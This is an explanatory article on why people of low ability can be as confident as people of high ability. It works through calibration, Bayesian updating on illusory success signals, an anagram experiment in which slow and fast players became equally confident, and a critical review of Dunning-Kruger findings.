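# Illusory signals of success: how people of low ability can become as confident as people of high ability

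## Confidence, ability and the signals that connect them

People judge how good they are at something from signs such as solving a problem, having an answer feel right, passing a stage or winning. Psychologists have compared these self-judgments with actual results since at least the 1960s, and economists later did the same. In some of their experiments, weak and strong performers end up almost equally confident. This is partly because some signs appear almost as often for people of low ability as for people of high ability.

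Suppose Joan and Peter sit the same ten-question test. Joan can solve about 3 in 10 questions of this kind, and Peter about 8. Before they see their results, both expect to have got 7 right. Peter's estimate is close and Joan's is far too high, but someone who heard only their estimates could not tell who was more able.

Ability here means a person's chance of doing well on a kind of task, so Joan's is 30% per question and Peter's is 80%. Performance is what a person achieves on one occasion, and luck can push it above or below their ability. If Joan's chance is the same on every question, she will score 2, 3 or 4 on about 70% of such tests, and 7 or more on about 1%. Confidence is a person's stated estimate of their own score, rank or chance of success. High confidence is not necessarily a mistake, and Peter's estimate of 7 is, if anything, slightly low.

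Calibration is the agreement between confidence and results over many judgments. A well-calibrated person succeeds at about 70% of the things they gave a 70% chance. Joan's forecast amounts to 70% per question, and she gets 30% right, so she is badly miscalibrated. Most people are better calibrated. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported that people in early studies were typically right about 60% of the time when they put their chances at 70%, and about 75% when they put them at 90%. About a fifth of the answers they called absolutely certain were wrong, though they trusted those answers enough to bet money on them.

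A person can be well calibrated without knowing which of their answers are wrong. If Peter gives each of ten answers 80% confidence and gets eight right, he is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which two are wrong. He lacks error sensitivity, a person's ability to tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), who call this metacognitive sensitivity, measured it in *Skill and self-knowledge* by asking for a confidence rating after every puzzle and checking whether ratings were higher for correct answers.

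### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

"Overconfidence" covers at least three different errors, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), pulled apart:

- **Overestimation** is thinking one's score is higher than it is. Joan expects 7 and gets 3.
- **Overplacement** is thinking one ranks higher than one does. Joan expects to tie with Peter, who beats her by 5.
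- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's estimate is accurate. Peter is 90% sure that he will score between 6 and 8, when the chance is about 59%.

People tend to miss Peter's case. His best guess is only slightly low, so he does not overestimate himself. His mistake is making his range too narrow. To be 90% sure, he would have to widen it to run from 6 to 10.

Moore and Healy measure overplacement as the gap a person believes exists between their own score and someone else's, minus the real gap. Joan believes the gap is 0, but it is −5, so she overplaces herself by 5 points. Peter also expects a tie, but his real gap is +5, so he underplaces himself by 5 points. People who believe they are equal can therefore make large errors in opposite directions.

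Many experiments cannot separate these errors. A common method is to ask for the probability that one particular answer is right, and a person who says 90% too often is both overestimating their performance and being too certain. Moore and Healy found this method in roughly 74% of studies of overestimation. Asking for a total score, as in the example of Joan and Peter, makes it easier to tell the errors apart, because a person can give a low estimate and still be too sure of it.

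### Three claims about low performers

Writers on the subject often confuse three statements: that low performers overestimate themselves more than high performers do, that low performers are as confident as high performers, and that low performers are more confident. The differences are visible on a graph with skill on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 10 questions solved, and the score people expect on the vertical axis. If people knew their own skill perfectly, their expected scores would fall on a diagonal line with a slope of 1, with Joan at 3 and Peter at 8. Each of the three statements corresponds to a different line.

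| | Joan (solves 3) expects | Peter (solves 8) expects | Slope | Joan's error | Peter's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect self-knowledge | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low performers overestimate more | 6 | 8 | 0.4 | +3 | 0 |
| Low performers are equally confident | 7 | 7 | 0 | +4 | −1 |
| Low performers are more confident | 8 | 6 | −0.4 | +5 | −2 |

Low performers overestimate themselves more than high performers whenever the line is shallower than the diagonal, even if it still rises and better performers rightly expect better scores. The line has to be flat for low performers to be as confident as high performers, and it has to fall for them to be more confident. Joan overestimates herself more than Peter does in all three of the lower rows, so finding that she does is not enough to tell which row she is in.

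There is plenty of evidence that people's estimates of their scores rise less steeply than their actual scores. *Choosing Complexity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people took a short version of the Raven test, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and guessed their scores out of 11. Most guessed within 2 points, and the errors were spread roughly evenly on either side of zero, but low scorers tended to guess too high and high scorers too low.

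McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, point out that this result appears whenever two measures are imperfectly related. They compare it to height and weight: very tall people are heavier than average, but on the whole their weight is less extreme than their height. In the same way, people with extreme scores hold less extreme opinions of themselves, whatever the reason. A shallow line by itself is therefore weak evidence that the least able are especially bad at judging themselves.

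The best-known example is the Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most. The psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger published it in 1999. Here the name refers only to the data, not to any explanation of them, and McIntosh and Della Sala accuse Dunning himself of blurring the two. In popular accounts, the incompetent usually think they are better than the competent. Yarkoni (2010), in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn’t*, objected that Kruger and Dunning never found this, since confidence in their data rises with performance at every step. The rise is small, though. According to Fortune (2023), their lowest scorers thought they had beaten 62% of the other test-takers and their highest scorers 68%. The actual ranks of the bottom and top quarters of a group differ by about 75 percentile points on average, so self-estimates rose by only about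 0.08 points for each point of actual rank. McIntosh and colleagues also found in their own experiment that poor performers were less confident than good ones but overestimated themselves more.

The claim that people of low and high ability are equally confident is stronger than the claim that confidence rises only slightly with ability, but weaker than the popular story that the least able are the most confident. Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2018), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, found nearly equal confidence among people who had passed the easy first stage of an anagram game and chosen to play on. In a small sample, however, a slope of 0.08 is hard to tell apart from a slope of 0, and "no significant difference" in confidence is compatible with either.

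### Signals, and how much they are worth

A performance signal is anything a person takes as evidence of how well they are doing. Moore and Healy give the example of a student's gut feeling after taking the SAT, the American college admissions test, days or weeks before the score arrives. A finished puzzle or a teacher's nod can also be a performance signal.

How informative a signal is depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if ability is high divided by its probability if ability is low. Suppose Peter has high ability and Joan has low ability. Peter solves a given test question with probability 0.8 and Joan with probability 0.3, so solving one has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. Now suppose the test opens with warm-up questions so easy that Peter solves 98% of them and Joan 95%. Solving a warm-up question has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03,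 so it is almost no evidence of high ability, although it may feel just as good.

An illusory performance signal raises confidence more than its likelihood ratio warrants. In the clearest case, the signal is equally likely at high and low ability, so the ratio is exactly 1 and a careful person would not change their confidence at all. The success itself can be real. Joan did solve the warm-up question, but she concludes too much from it about her ability.

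Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, fixes how much a signal warrants. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is what a person believes before the signal, and the posterior is what they believe after it. Suppose a third person, Clare, knows that she has either Joan's ability or Peter's, and thinks the two equally likely. Her prior odds of high ability are 1 to 1. She solves one real test question, so her posterior odds are 1 × 2.7, or 2.7 to 1, a probability of about 73%. If she had failed the question, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.7, and her probability of high ability would have dropped to about 22%.

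Suppose instead that Clare has solved only three warm-up questions. If luck on one question has no bearing on luck on the next, she multiplies her odds by 1.03 three times. That gives odds of 1.1 to 1, or about 52%, so she has learned almost nothing. But if she treats each warm-up success as a success on a real question, she multiplies by 2.7 three times and arrives at 19 to 1, or 95%. Joan and Peter could easily make the same mistake. Joan will solve all three warm-up questions about 86% of the time and Peter about 94%. If both do so, and both start from even odds, the mistake leaves each of them 95% sure of having high ability.

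The figures of 73% and 52% are examples of the Bayesian benchmark, the belief that Bayes' rule gives from a person's stated prior and the true reliability of the signals. People depart from this benchmark in more than one way. One is conservatism, which is revising a belief in the right direction but by less than the benchmark, as Clare would if a solved test question moved her from 50% to only 60%. The same person can be conservative about informative signals and credulous about empty ones. Moore and Healy base their theory on Bayes' rule but do not think that people follow it exactly. They rely on the looser regularity that a revised estimate usually falls between the old belief and the new evidence.

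A signal can also come from a person's own imagination. In Lévy-Garboua and colleagues' model, a contrarian signal is an imagined outcome opposite to the one a person expects, which the person treats as evidence. For example, someone nearly sure of failing pictures a success and becomes more hopeful.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In their review, *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) noted that the switch comes when people get about 75% right on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers.

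Moore and Healy showed the effect with 82 students, each of whom took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions and estimated their score before seeing the answers. On average, they scored 8.86 on the easy quizzes and guessed 8.64, scored 5.92 on the medium ones and guessed 5.93, and scored 0.71 on the hard ones and guessed 1.50. Before each quiz they expected a little over 5. When a quiz turned out harder or easier than that, they adjusted their estimates most of the way to their actual score. They made the opposite error when comparing themselves with a randomly chosen participant, overrating themselves on easy quizzes and underrating themselves on hard ones, because they knew even less about the other person's score than about their own.

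The hard-easy effect is another case of the shallow line, with sets of questions instead of people along the horizontal axis. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle proved that it appears exactly when average confidence rises less than one for one with the proportion of correct answers. Almost everyone meets that condition, including an undergraduate who clicks through a 45-minute experiment in 3 minutes and gives ratings unrelated to the questions. Even an ideal judge who gives every question its true probability meets it, because luck alone makes some tests come out better than others. Merkle concluded that the presence of the effect cannot help distinguish between theories of confidence. Juslin and colleagues had already found that it nearly vanished from two-answer quiz data once they corrected for two statistical artefacts, one of which is that errors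 at the ends of a probability scale can go only one way.

Difficulty also depends on the person. A test that is easy for Peter may be hard for Joan, so if people are overconfident on hard tasks, she should be more overconfident than he is. For this reason, Lévy-Garboua and colleagues treat the Dunning-Kruger pattern as a by-product of the hard-easy effect.

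## An experiment in which weak and strong players became equally confident

Lévy-Garboua and colleagues ran their anagram game in Paris and Montreal with 410 people, about 80% of them students. They modelled it on double-or-quits quiz shows such as *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where contestants win a small prize on easy questions and then decide whether to risk it on harder ones. After passing the easy stage and deciding to go on, the slowest players were about as confident as the fastest but much less likely to pass the next stage.

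### The game

The easy stage, called the training level, had nine rounds. In each round players had up to eight minutes to solve six anagrams, and they passed the level if they solved 36 of the 54. Passing therefore took between six and nine rounds. The screen confirmed each correct answer and showed a running total next to the 36 required.

Players who passed could leave with €10 or go on to a middle level of three rounds. If they passed that too, they had the same choice before a high level of three more rounds. The pass mark stayed at two-thirds, but each round now contained more anagrams.

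| Level | Payment for failing | Payment for passing and stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Training | €2 | €10 |
| Middle | €4 | €14 |
| High | €11 | €26 |

Someone who plans to stop after the middle level needs a 60% chance of passing it to break even, since 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10. The prospect of winning €26 lowers the chance needed. A player who is sure to pass the high level after passing the middle one needs only a 27% chance of passing the middle level.

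The two harder levels came in two versions. In the "wall" version, both levels had ten anagrams per round, and players had to solve 20 out of 30 to pass each level. In the "hill" version, the middle level had eight per round (16 out of 24 to pass) and the high level had twelve (24 out of 36). Both versions required 40 solved anagrams in total, but the wall was harder at first. The researchers assigned 101 people to the wall and 106 to the hill, and let the other 203 choose after training.

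The researchers also divided the players into thirds by how many anagrams they solved per minute in the first four rounds. This speed is only an estimate of ability, but it predicted later results well.

Players stated their chances of passing, on a scale from 0 to 100, at three moments:

- before the first round, after a one-minute slide of solved examples;
- after round four;
- after training, but only if they had passed and chosen to go on.

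They rated all three levels the first two times, and only the two that remained the last time. The software rejected any answer that gave a harder level a better chance than an easier one.

### Confidence before, during and after training

Players underrated themselves at the easy stage. On average they gave themselves a 77% chance of passing training, and 87% passed. The 77% is probably the average from before the game, although Lévy-Garboua and colleagues date it to after round four. Average confidence in the groups assigned to the wall and the hill was 80% and 77% before the first round, and had fallen to 71% in both after round four.

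The same two groups overrated themselves at the harder levels. Before the game, they put their chances of passing at about 60% for the middle level and between 40% and 47% for the high level. Only 85 of the 410 players (21%) passed the middle level, though this slightly understates how many could have, because it counts everyone who chose to stop after training as not having passed.

At first, faster players were more confident than slower ones. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level both before round one and after round four, and it widened over those four rounds. The average number of anagrams solved fell from 5.5 in round one to 4.2 in round four, and slower players rightly became less hopeful as they saw their own results getting worse.

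Further training cancelled the correction that the first four rounds had produced. Results improved in rounds five and six, as players who had fallen behind worked harder, and fell again once most were sure of passing and eased off. By the end of training, the confidence of the low and medium thirds had risen again, while that of the high third had barely moved. Among the 275 players who had passed and chosen to go on, the differences in confidence between the thirds were no longer significant for either the middle or the high level. The low third was about as confident as it had been before the first round.

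The three groups did not go on to do equally well. The researchers report how many people in each third reached each stage, and these counts give the pass rates:

| | Low ability | Medium ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 137 | 142 | 131 |
| Anagrams per minute, rounds 1–4 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Passed training | 102 (74%) | 127 (89%) | 128 (98%) |
| Of those, chose to go on | 55 (54%) | 103 (81%) | 117 (91%) |
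| Of those, passed the middle level | 5 (9%) | 25 (24%) | 55 (47%) |

Of the 55 low-ability players who went on, only five passed, so their true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 20%. Even 20% is less than half the rate of the high-ability third.

It is less certain that the players were equally confident than that their results differed. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, a test on groups of this size would miss a real gap of 5 points between the low and high thirds about half the time. In a 2015 version of the paper, Lévy-Garboua and colleagues also found no difference, but they used a stricter test, which makes differences harder to find, so this adds no support. Still, a 5-point gap in confidence would be much smaller than the 38-point gap in the pass rate.

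Players were also bad at judging the difference between the wall and the hill. Just before the middle level, those assigned to the wall gave themselves a 60% chance of passing it and those assigned to the hill 56%, which was not a significant difference. Only 31% of the wall players and 43% of the hill players passed. The wall players also expected the high level to be much harder than the middle one, although the two were the same. When they got there they judged it correctly, and 95% of them went on, compared with 72% on the hill.

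### A misleading cue

To find out what players based their confidence on, the researchers fitted two regressions to data from the 275 who went on, using the same predictors in both. One predicted how confident a player was about the middle level, and the other predicted whether the player passed it. If players based their confidence on the right evidence, the two columns below would look alike.

| Comparison between otherwise similar players | Difference in confidence (points) | Difference in chance of passing (points) |
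|---|---|---|
| One more round needed to solve 36 anagrams | +2.4 | −11.5 |
| One more anagram per minute in rounds 1–4 | −0.7 (not significant) | +6.2 |
| Five or six anagrams solved in every round from 5 to 9, against three or fewer | +10.7 | +34.8 |
| 10 points more confidence after round four | +7.8 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Hill instead of wall | −4.6 | +9.7 (not significant) |

The most surprising result, in the first row, is that players who took longer to pass training were more confident about the next level but less likely to pass it. For example, if a player who needed six rounds put their chance of passing at 55% and had a 50% chance, an otherwise similar player who needed nine rounds would put theirs at about 62% (3 × 2.4, or about 7 points higher) and have a chance of about 15% (3 × 11.5, or about 35 points lower).

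Since the regression compares players who did about equally well in rounds five to nine, most of those who passed late had probably started slowly. They had already become less confident after round four, and then they passed. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues call this an illusory signal from a lucky initial success, and they explain the rise in confidence with their model of doubt and imagined success.

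Passing training at all was weak evidence of high ability, since 98% of the high third and 74% of the low third passed, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Passing only in the last round was evidence of low ability, so players who did so should have become less confident.

The other rows show that players did respond to good evidence. Those who solved nearly everything in the later rounds were more confident and more likely to pass, though their confidence rose by much less than their chances. Players' speed in the first four rounds had no visible effect on their confidence after training once their confidence after round four was taken into account. Confidence after round four strongly predicted confidence after training, but it did not help to predict who would pass.

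### What overconfidence cost the players

Given what they believed, most players were right to go on. The average wall player who did so reported a 60% chance of passing the middle level and a 43% chance of passing the high level. This means a 40% chance of €4, a 17% chance of €11 and a 43% chance of €26, worth about €14.65 on average, compared with €10 for stopping. The low-ability players had a 9% chance of passing the middle level. Even if all five who passed it had gone on to win €26, going on would have been worth only about €6 on average.

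Continuing after training raised the high third's average earnings and lowered those of the other two thirds. If everyone who passed training had stopped there, the low third would have earned about €8.00 per person, the medium third €9.20 and the high third €9.80. They actually earned €6.00, €7.70 and €11.70.

Lévy-Garboua and colleagues measured the cost in another way. They calculated, for each of the 275 players, whether going on was a good bet given the chance of passing that the second regression predicted, and whether it looked like a good bet given the confidence that the first regression predicted. This sorted the players into four groups:

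| Group | Good bet on predicted chances? | Good bet on predicted confidence? | Share of players | Failed the middle level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and calibrated | Yes | Yes | 47% | 52% |
| Overconfident | No | Yes | 36% | 91% |
| Unable and calibrated | No | No | 12% | 78% |
| Underconfident | Yes | No | 5% | 57% |

More than a third of those who went on were overconfident, and nine in ten of these overconfident players failed. Confidence would not have helped players decide whether to go on, since 69% failed when it favoured going on and 70% failed when it favoured stopping. The predicted chances were much more useful, since 52% failed when they favoured going on and 88% failed when they favoured stopping. This comparison somewhat overstates how useful the predictions were, because the researchers fitted and tested them on the same 275 players.

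Most of this overconfidence was there from the start. The true chances of 190 players were too poor to justify going on, but before the first round, 159 of them had already stated chances high enough to make it look worthwhile.

The same team's larger project had similar pass rates. *An experimental investigation of the efficiency of educational systems* (Askari, Gazel and Lévy-Garboua, 2015) describes five versions of the game with 779 players, of whom 84% passed training, 20% the middle level and fewer than 11% the high level. Players who could choose between the wall and the hill failed more often than those who could not. Askari and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, which led more of these players to pick the harder path, but the choice of path can explain only part of the difference. Among the 410 players, 71% of those who could choose and went on took the wall. If that whole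 group had passed at the same rates as the players assigned to each path, about 34% of them would have passed the middle level, but only 25% did.

### Who was left to ask

After training, the researchers measured confidence only among players who had decided to go on. These were 55 of the 137 people in the low third and 117 of the 131 in the high third. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues note that players who were more confident beforehand were more likely to go on. So the low-ability players who remained were probably the most confident of their group, while nearly all the high-ability players remained.

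This alone could shrink the confidence gap between the groups. Suppose five low-ability players pass training and rate their chances at the next level at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, an average of 40%. Five high-ability players rate theirs at 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, an average of 60%. Only those who gave at least 40% go on. The three remaining low-ability players average 50% and the five high-ability players still average 60%, so the gap has halved, from 20 percentage points to 10, although no player's confidence has changed.

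Players who went on were more able than average, so the researchers raised the earlier confidence figures by the amount that this extra ability would predict. But this adjustment does not account for the more confident players staying among those of equal ability. Adjusting for each player's earlier confidence would have dealt with this better, and so would the simpler step of comparing the confidence of the same 275 people before, during and after training.

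The late-pass cue has a related weakness. The regression controls for confidence after round four, but not for later changes in confidence. After barely passing in round nine, a relieved player would go on, but a discouraged one would take the €10 and never give a final estimate. If only the relieved players remain, late passers will look more confident even if passing late discouraged as many people as it encouraged.

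Lévy-Garboua and colleagues recognize this kind of problem in other studies, where the players who take bad news most to heart leave and so drop out of the data. They argue that it does not arise in their study because everyone who fails has to leave. However, players who pass can still choose to leave.

Among the people who went on, the low third was about as confident as the high third and passed about a fifth as often. Selection may explain why their confidence was equal, but anyone who met only those people, as an examiner or employer meets only those who apply, would still have learned little about their ability from how confident they were. The stronger claim, that passing training made low-ability people in general as confident as high-ability people, remains doubtful.

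### Unpaid estimates

Players earned money for passing levels but not for accurate estimates. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues chose not to pay for accuracy because doing so might have changed how people played. A player who had predicted failure would have less reason to try if being right earned a bonus. A cautious player might also adjust the three estimates to hedge against being wrong.

Paying people to report their beliefs about their performance can change how they perform. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, give the example of a multiple-choice question followed by a paid question about whether the answer was right. Someone who doesn't know the answer may do best to pick one that is obviously wrong and then report, with great certainty, that it is wrong. Pęski and Stewart worked out which questions avoid this problem. Researchers can always pay people for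 an honest estimate of how much money they expect to earn from a task without distorting how they do it. In a test that pays for each right answer, they can't do the same for people's estimates of their chance of scoring above some cutoff.

The anagram game paid players for crossing a cutoff. If there were only one further level, paying €14 for a pass and €4 for a fail, a player with a chance *p* of passing would expect to earn 4 + 10*p* euros. Asking for *p* would then be equivalent to asking for expected earnings, and the experimenters could safely pay for the answer. In the real game, the two questions were not equivalent because players who passed the middle level could go on to a third.

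The unpaid estimates were probably not careless, since they predicted who would go on. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues also cite two comparisons in which unpaid estimates were at least as good as estimates rewarded under a standard payment rule.

### A cleaner design

Nobody assigned players at random to pass early or late. Those who passed late had started slowly and then caught up, and they may have differed from the others in ways that their speed did not reflect, such as persistence or optimism. To show that a cue causes confidence, experimenters have to control who receives it.

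In *Confidence and career choices*, Barron and Gravert (2020) used an intelligence test to change people's confidence. They randomly gave each group of ten people either an easy or a hard version, and asked everyone how likely they were to be in the top half of their group. Since the whole group took the same version, finding the test easy was no reason to expect a high rank. The easy version still raised people's estimates, mostly among those in the bottom half.

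Participants then did a tedious task and chose how to be paid for it. One option was a fixed rate, and the other paid more to people in the top half and nothing to the rest. Those who had taken the easy test chose the second option more often, which cut the earnings of the bottom half by about 40%. Barron and Gravert asked participants to estimate their rank before this choice, so no one was missing from the data. The anagram players estimated their chance of passing instead, so the result supports the general idea of an illusory signal but doesn't confirm the late-pass cue.

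Greater confidence can help a team. In *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) also used easy and hard quizzes to shift people's confidence, and found that overconfident people worked harder for their team and raised its revenue.

The anagram game could use the same method. Everyone would get the same 54 training anagrams, but a random half of the players would get the easy ones first and the rest would get the hard ones first. Players of equal ability would then reach 36 in different rounds because of the order they were given. Everyone who passed would estimate their chances before deciding whether to go on, and the experimenters would pay for accuracy. They would also ask a random selection of those who wanted to stop to play the middle level anyway, for a guaranteed fee on top of their €10, to learn how well the players who stopped would have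 done.

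## How closely confidence follows skill

Equal confidence, as among the anagram players who went on, is the exception. In most studies, people who do badly expect lower scores than people who do well and are less sure of their estimates. But the two groups' expectations differ by much less than their scores. In some studies, the difference in expectations almost disappears, mostly when researchers ask people how they rank against others.

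### Kruger and Dunning's four tests

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested undergraduates at Cornell University in four ways:

- 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and did well if their ratings agreed with those of professional comedians;
- 45 students answered 20 logical reasoning questions from a guide to the law school admission test;
- 84 students answered 20 questions on English grammar;
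- 140 students solved ten card problems, each of which showed four cards and a rule about them and asked which cards to turn over to check the rule.

Afterwards, students placed themselves on a percentile scale from 0 (the bottom of their peers) to 99 (the top), with 50 as average. On every test except the humour one, they also estimated how many questions they had got right. Kruger and Dunning then sorted the students into quarters by actual score.

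On the humour test, the lowest quarter came at the 12th percentile on average and put themselves at the 58th. The other three tests gave these results:

| | Logic | Grammar | Card problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter: actual percentile | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Lowest quarter: estimated percentile | 62 | 61 | 53 |
| Highest quarter: actual percentile | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Highest quarter: estimated percentile | 68 | 70 | 79 |
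| Lowest quarter: actual score | 9.6 of 20 | 9.2 of 20 | 0.3 of 10 |
| Lowest quarter: estimated score | 14.2 | 12.9 | 5.5 |
| Highest quarter: actual score | 16.9 of 20 | 16.4 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Highest quarter: estimated score | 14.0 | 16.9 | about 9 |

In their summary, Kruger and Dunning report that students in the lowest quarter rated themselves at the 62nd percentile. That figure is the average of how those students rated their general ability at the skill in the four tests (58th, 68th, 67th and 55th).

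On the grammar and card tests, the highest quarter expected clearly better scores than the lowest. On the logic test, both quarters expected about 14 out of 20, though their actual scores differed by 7. The low and high scorers were equally confident, as they were among the anagram players, but the lowest quarter had only 11 students and the highest 13. The percentiles of 62 and 68 that Fortune quoted also match the logic test, which was the smallest of the four.

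Estimates of rank can vary little with skill because strong students overestimate their classmates. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited the lowest and highest quarters back and gave each student five classmates' tests to mark. The highest quarter's marks agreed better with the true scores (an average correlation of 0.66, against 0.37 for the lowest quarter). Students then looked at their own tests again and revised their estimates. The highest quarter raised their estimated rank but not their estimated score. They had known roughly how well they had done, but had wrongly assumed that others had done as well. The lowest quarter did not lower their estimates, even after seeing better answers than their own.

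Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that answering a question and checking the answer take the same knowledge. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and then see nothing wrong with the sentence.

### Exams, debates and resuscitation

Dunning and Kruger later looked for the pattern outside the laboratory with Ehrlinger, Johnson and other colleagues. In *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), they asked 124 psychology students to estimate their scores as they finished a course exam. The lowest-scoring quarter expected 30.4 points out of 40 and got 22.2, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 32.9 and got 34.8.

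They also studied a college debating tournament whose organisers withheld all results until the six preliminary rounds were over. The lowest quarter of debaters thought they had won 59% of their matches but had actually won 22%. The highest quarter thought they had won 95% but had won 77%. Here the strong debaters were much more confident than the weak ones, and both groups were overconfident.

Ehrlinger and colleagues ran three more studies that rewarded accurate estimates, to test whether weak performers knew how they had done but preferred not to admit it. The errors remained. Across the exam and these three studies, the lowest quarter expected to get 60% of the available points on average and the highest quarter 76%, but their estimated percentiles were much closer, at 62 and 69. In one of the three, the lowest quarter knew they had done badly, expecting 38% of the points against the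 highest quarter's 73%, but still placed themselves at a slightly higher percentile than the highest quarter placed themselves.

*The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology rotation. Those who got a D+ or worse on the final exam had expected a B− on average, and those who got an A had expected a B+. The stronger students were more confident, but the two groups' expected grades were only two grade steps apart, while their real grades were at least eight steps apart.

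*The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes a resuscitation exercise after which the confidence of those who passed and those who failed was closer to equal. An examiner failed 36 of 95 first-year students, but only three of those 36, and none of the others, thought they had failed. Students who passed were therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to think they had passed as students who failed (the likelihood ratio).

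### How strong the link is

The usual measure of how closely self-ratings follow ability is the correlation between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise together in a straight line. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses, each of which had pooled many studies. The abilities ranged from intelligence and languages to sport and medical skills, and the data covered more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014). The average correlation was 0.29, with individual meta-analyses ranging from 0.09 to 0.63. Another meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a correlation of 0.32.

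A correlation of 0.29 is weak. If confidence and ability both follow a bell curve, the more confident of two people picked at random will be the more able one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence and ability were unrelated. Zell and Krizan found a closer link when people rated a specific skill instead of a broad one, and when the task was objective, familiar or simple. Similarly, on Kruger and Dunning's grammar test, students' actual scores had a correlation of 0.54 with their estimates of those scores, but only 0.14 with their ratings of their general grammatical ability.

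Güner Gültekin and Akıncı (2025), in *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group*, offered 414 business students in Istanbul bonus points for guessing a song that their lecturer liked. On average, the students put their chance of being right at about 63%, and about 45% were right. The correlation between confidence and success was 0.033, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The task probably didn't measure a skill. Students who had taken three courses with the lecturer guessed no better than students who had taken one. Each student made only one guess, scored as 0 or 100, so luck had a large effect on the scores. The result is what one would expect when people have no useful information about their chances, and it doesn't extend to exams or professional skills.

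Güner Gültekin and Akıncı also report that their overconfident students consistently failed and that their underconfident students were uniformly accurate. Their scoring makes this inevitable. A student who gives a 60% chance of being right counts as underestimating by 40 points if the guess is correct and as overestimating by 60 if it is wrong. Two students with the same judgment, even perfect judgment, can therefore end up in opposite groups because one was lucky.

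### How sure people are of their own estimates

People can be wrong about their score and know that they might be. Psychologists test this by asking people to estimate their score and then to say how confident they are in the estimate, which is called a second-order judgment. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, asked 653 first-year students in the United Arab Emirates for both after a quiz that counted towards their grade. The lowest-scoring quarter rated their confidence in their estimates at 3.2 out of 5 on average, and the next three quarters at 3.4, 3.7 and 3.9. In two earlier studies that the paper reviews, weak students also overestimated their scores but were less sure of their estimates than strong students were.

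The weak students' lower confidence does not seem to come from suspecting their own mistakes, because those with larger errors were more confident in their estimates. Coutinho and colleagues found that in the lowest quarter, an estimate 10 points further from the truth went with about 0.2 points more confidence, compared with about 0.5 points less in the highest quarter. They take this as support for Kruger and Dunning, since students who knew little could not tell a good estimate from a bad one.

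The data also fit a simpler explanation, that students feel surer of their estimates when they think they have done well. In every quarter, students who expected a higher score were surer of their estimate. Nearly all the errors in the lowest quarter were overestimates, so the students with the largest errors were mostly those who expected the highest scores. Underestimates were more common in the highest quarter, so students with large errors often expected the lowest scores. Confidence would therefore rise with error at the bottom and fall with error at the top, even without any difference in self-knowledge. The effect at the bottom was also small, with error explaining about 6% of the variation in confidence.

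Earlier results were mixed. Researchers who reanalysed one of the two earlier studies found that weak students' confidence in their estimates was unrelated to their accuracy. In another sample, of university students, confidence fell as error grew, but there the weak students had judged themselves better than the strong ones.

People who are too confident overall can still have some error sensitivity, meaning some sense of which of their answers are wrong. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023) gave 898 French-speaking medical students and doctors questions about vaccine efficacy, p-values and the meaning of test results. The participants answered poorly and were too confident, but their confidence still helped to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

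### How the pattern can arise without special blindness

Suppose 100 students each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on a ten-question test, and all of them know this and expect to score 5. By luck, the lowest-scoring quarter will average about 3 and the highest about 7. The lowest scorers will seem to overestimate themselves by 2 points and the highest to underestimate themselves by 2, although every student judged their own ability perfectly. On a second test, both quarters would average about 5, an effect called regression to the mean.

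In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, published by the British Psychological Society, McIntosh and Della Sala blame the effect on "double dipping". Researchers use the same test score to decide who is able and who has overestimated themselves, so bad luck on the test makes a person look both less able and more overconfident.

Removing luck from the test does not remove the pattern. On a graph of self-estimates against results, the slope of the best straight line is

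slope = correlation × (spread of self-estimates ÷ spread of results)

where spread is the standard deviation. In Coutinho and colleagues' quiz, the correlation was 0.49, the estimates had a spread of 11.5 points and the real scores 16, so the slope is 0.35. The class scored 67.8 on average and expected 78.5. A line through that point with a slope of 0.35 gives the last column of this table:

| Quarter | Actual score | Score students expected | Score the line predicts |
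|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 46.9 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| Second | 64.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 |
| Third | 75.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 |
| Highest | 88.8 | 86.2 | 85.9 |

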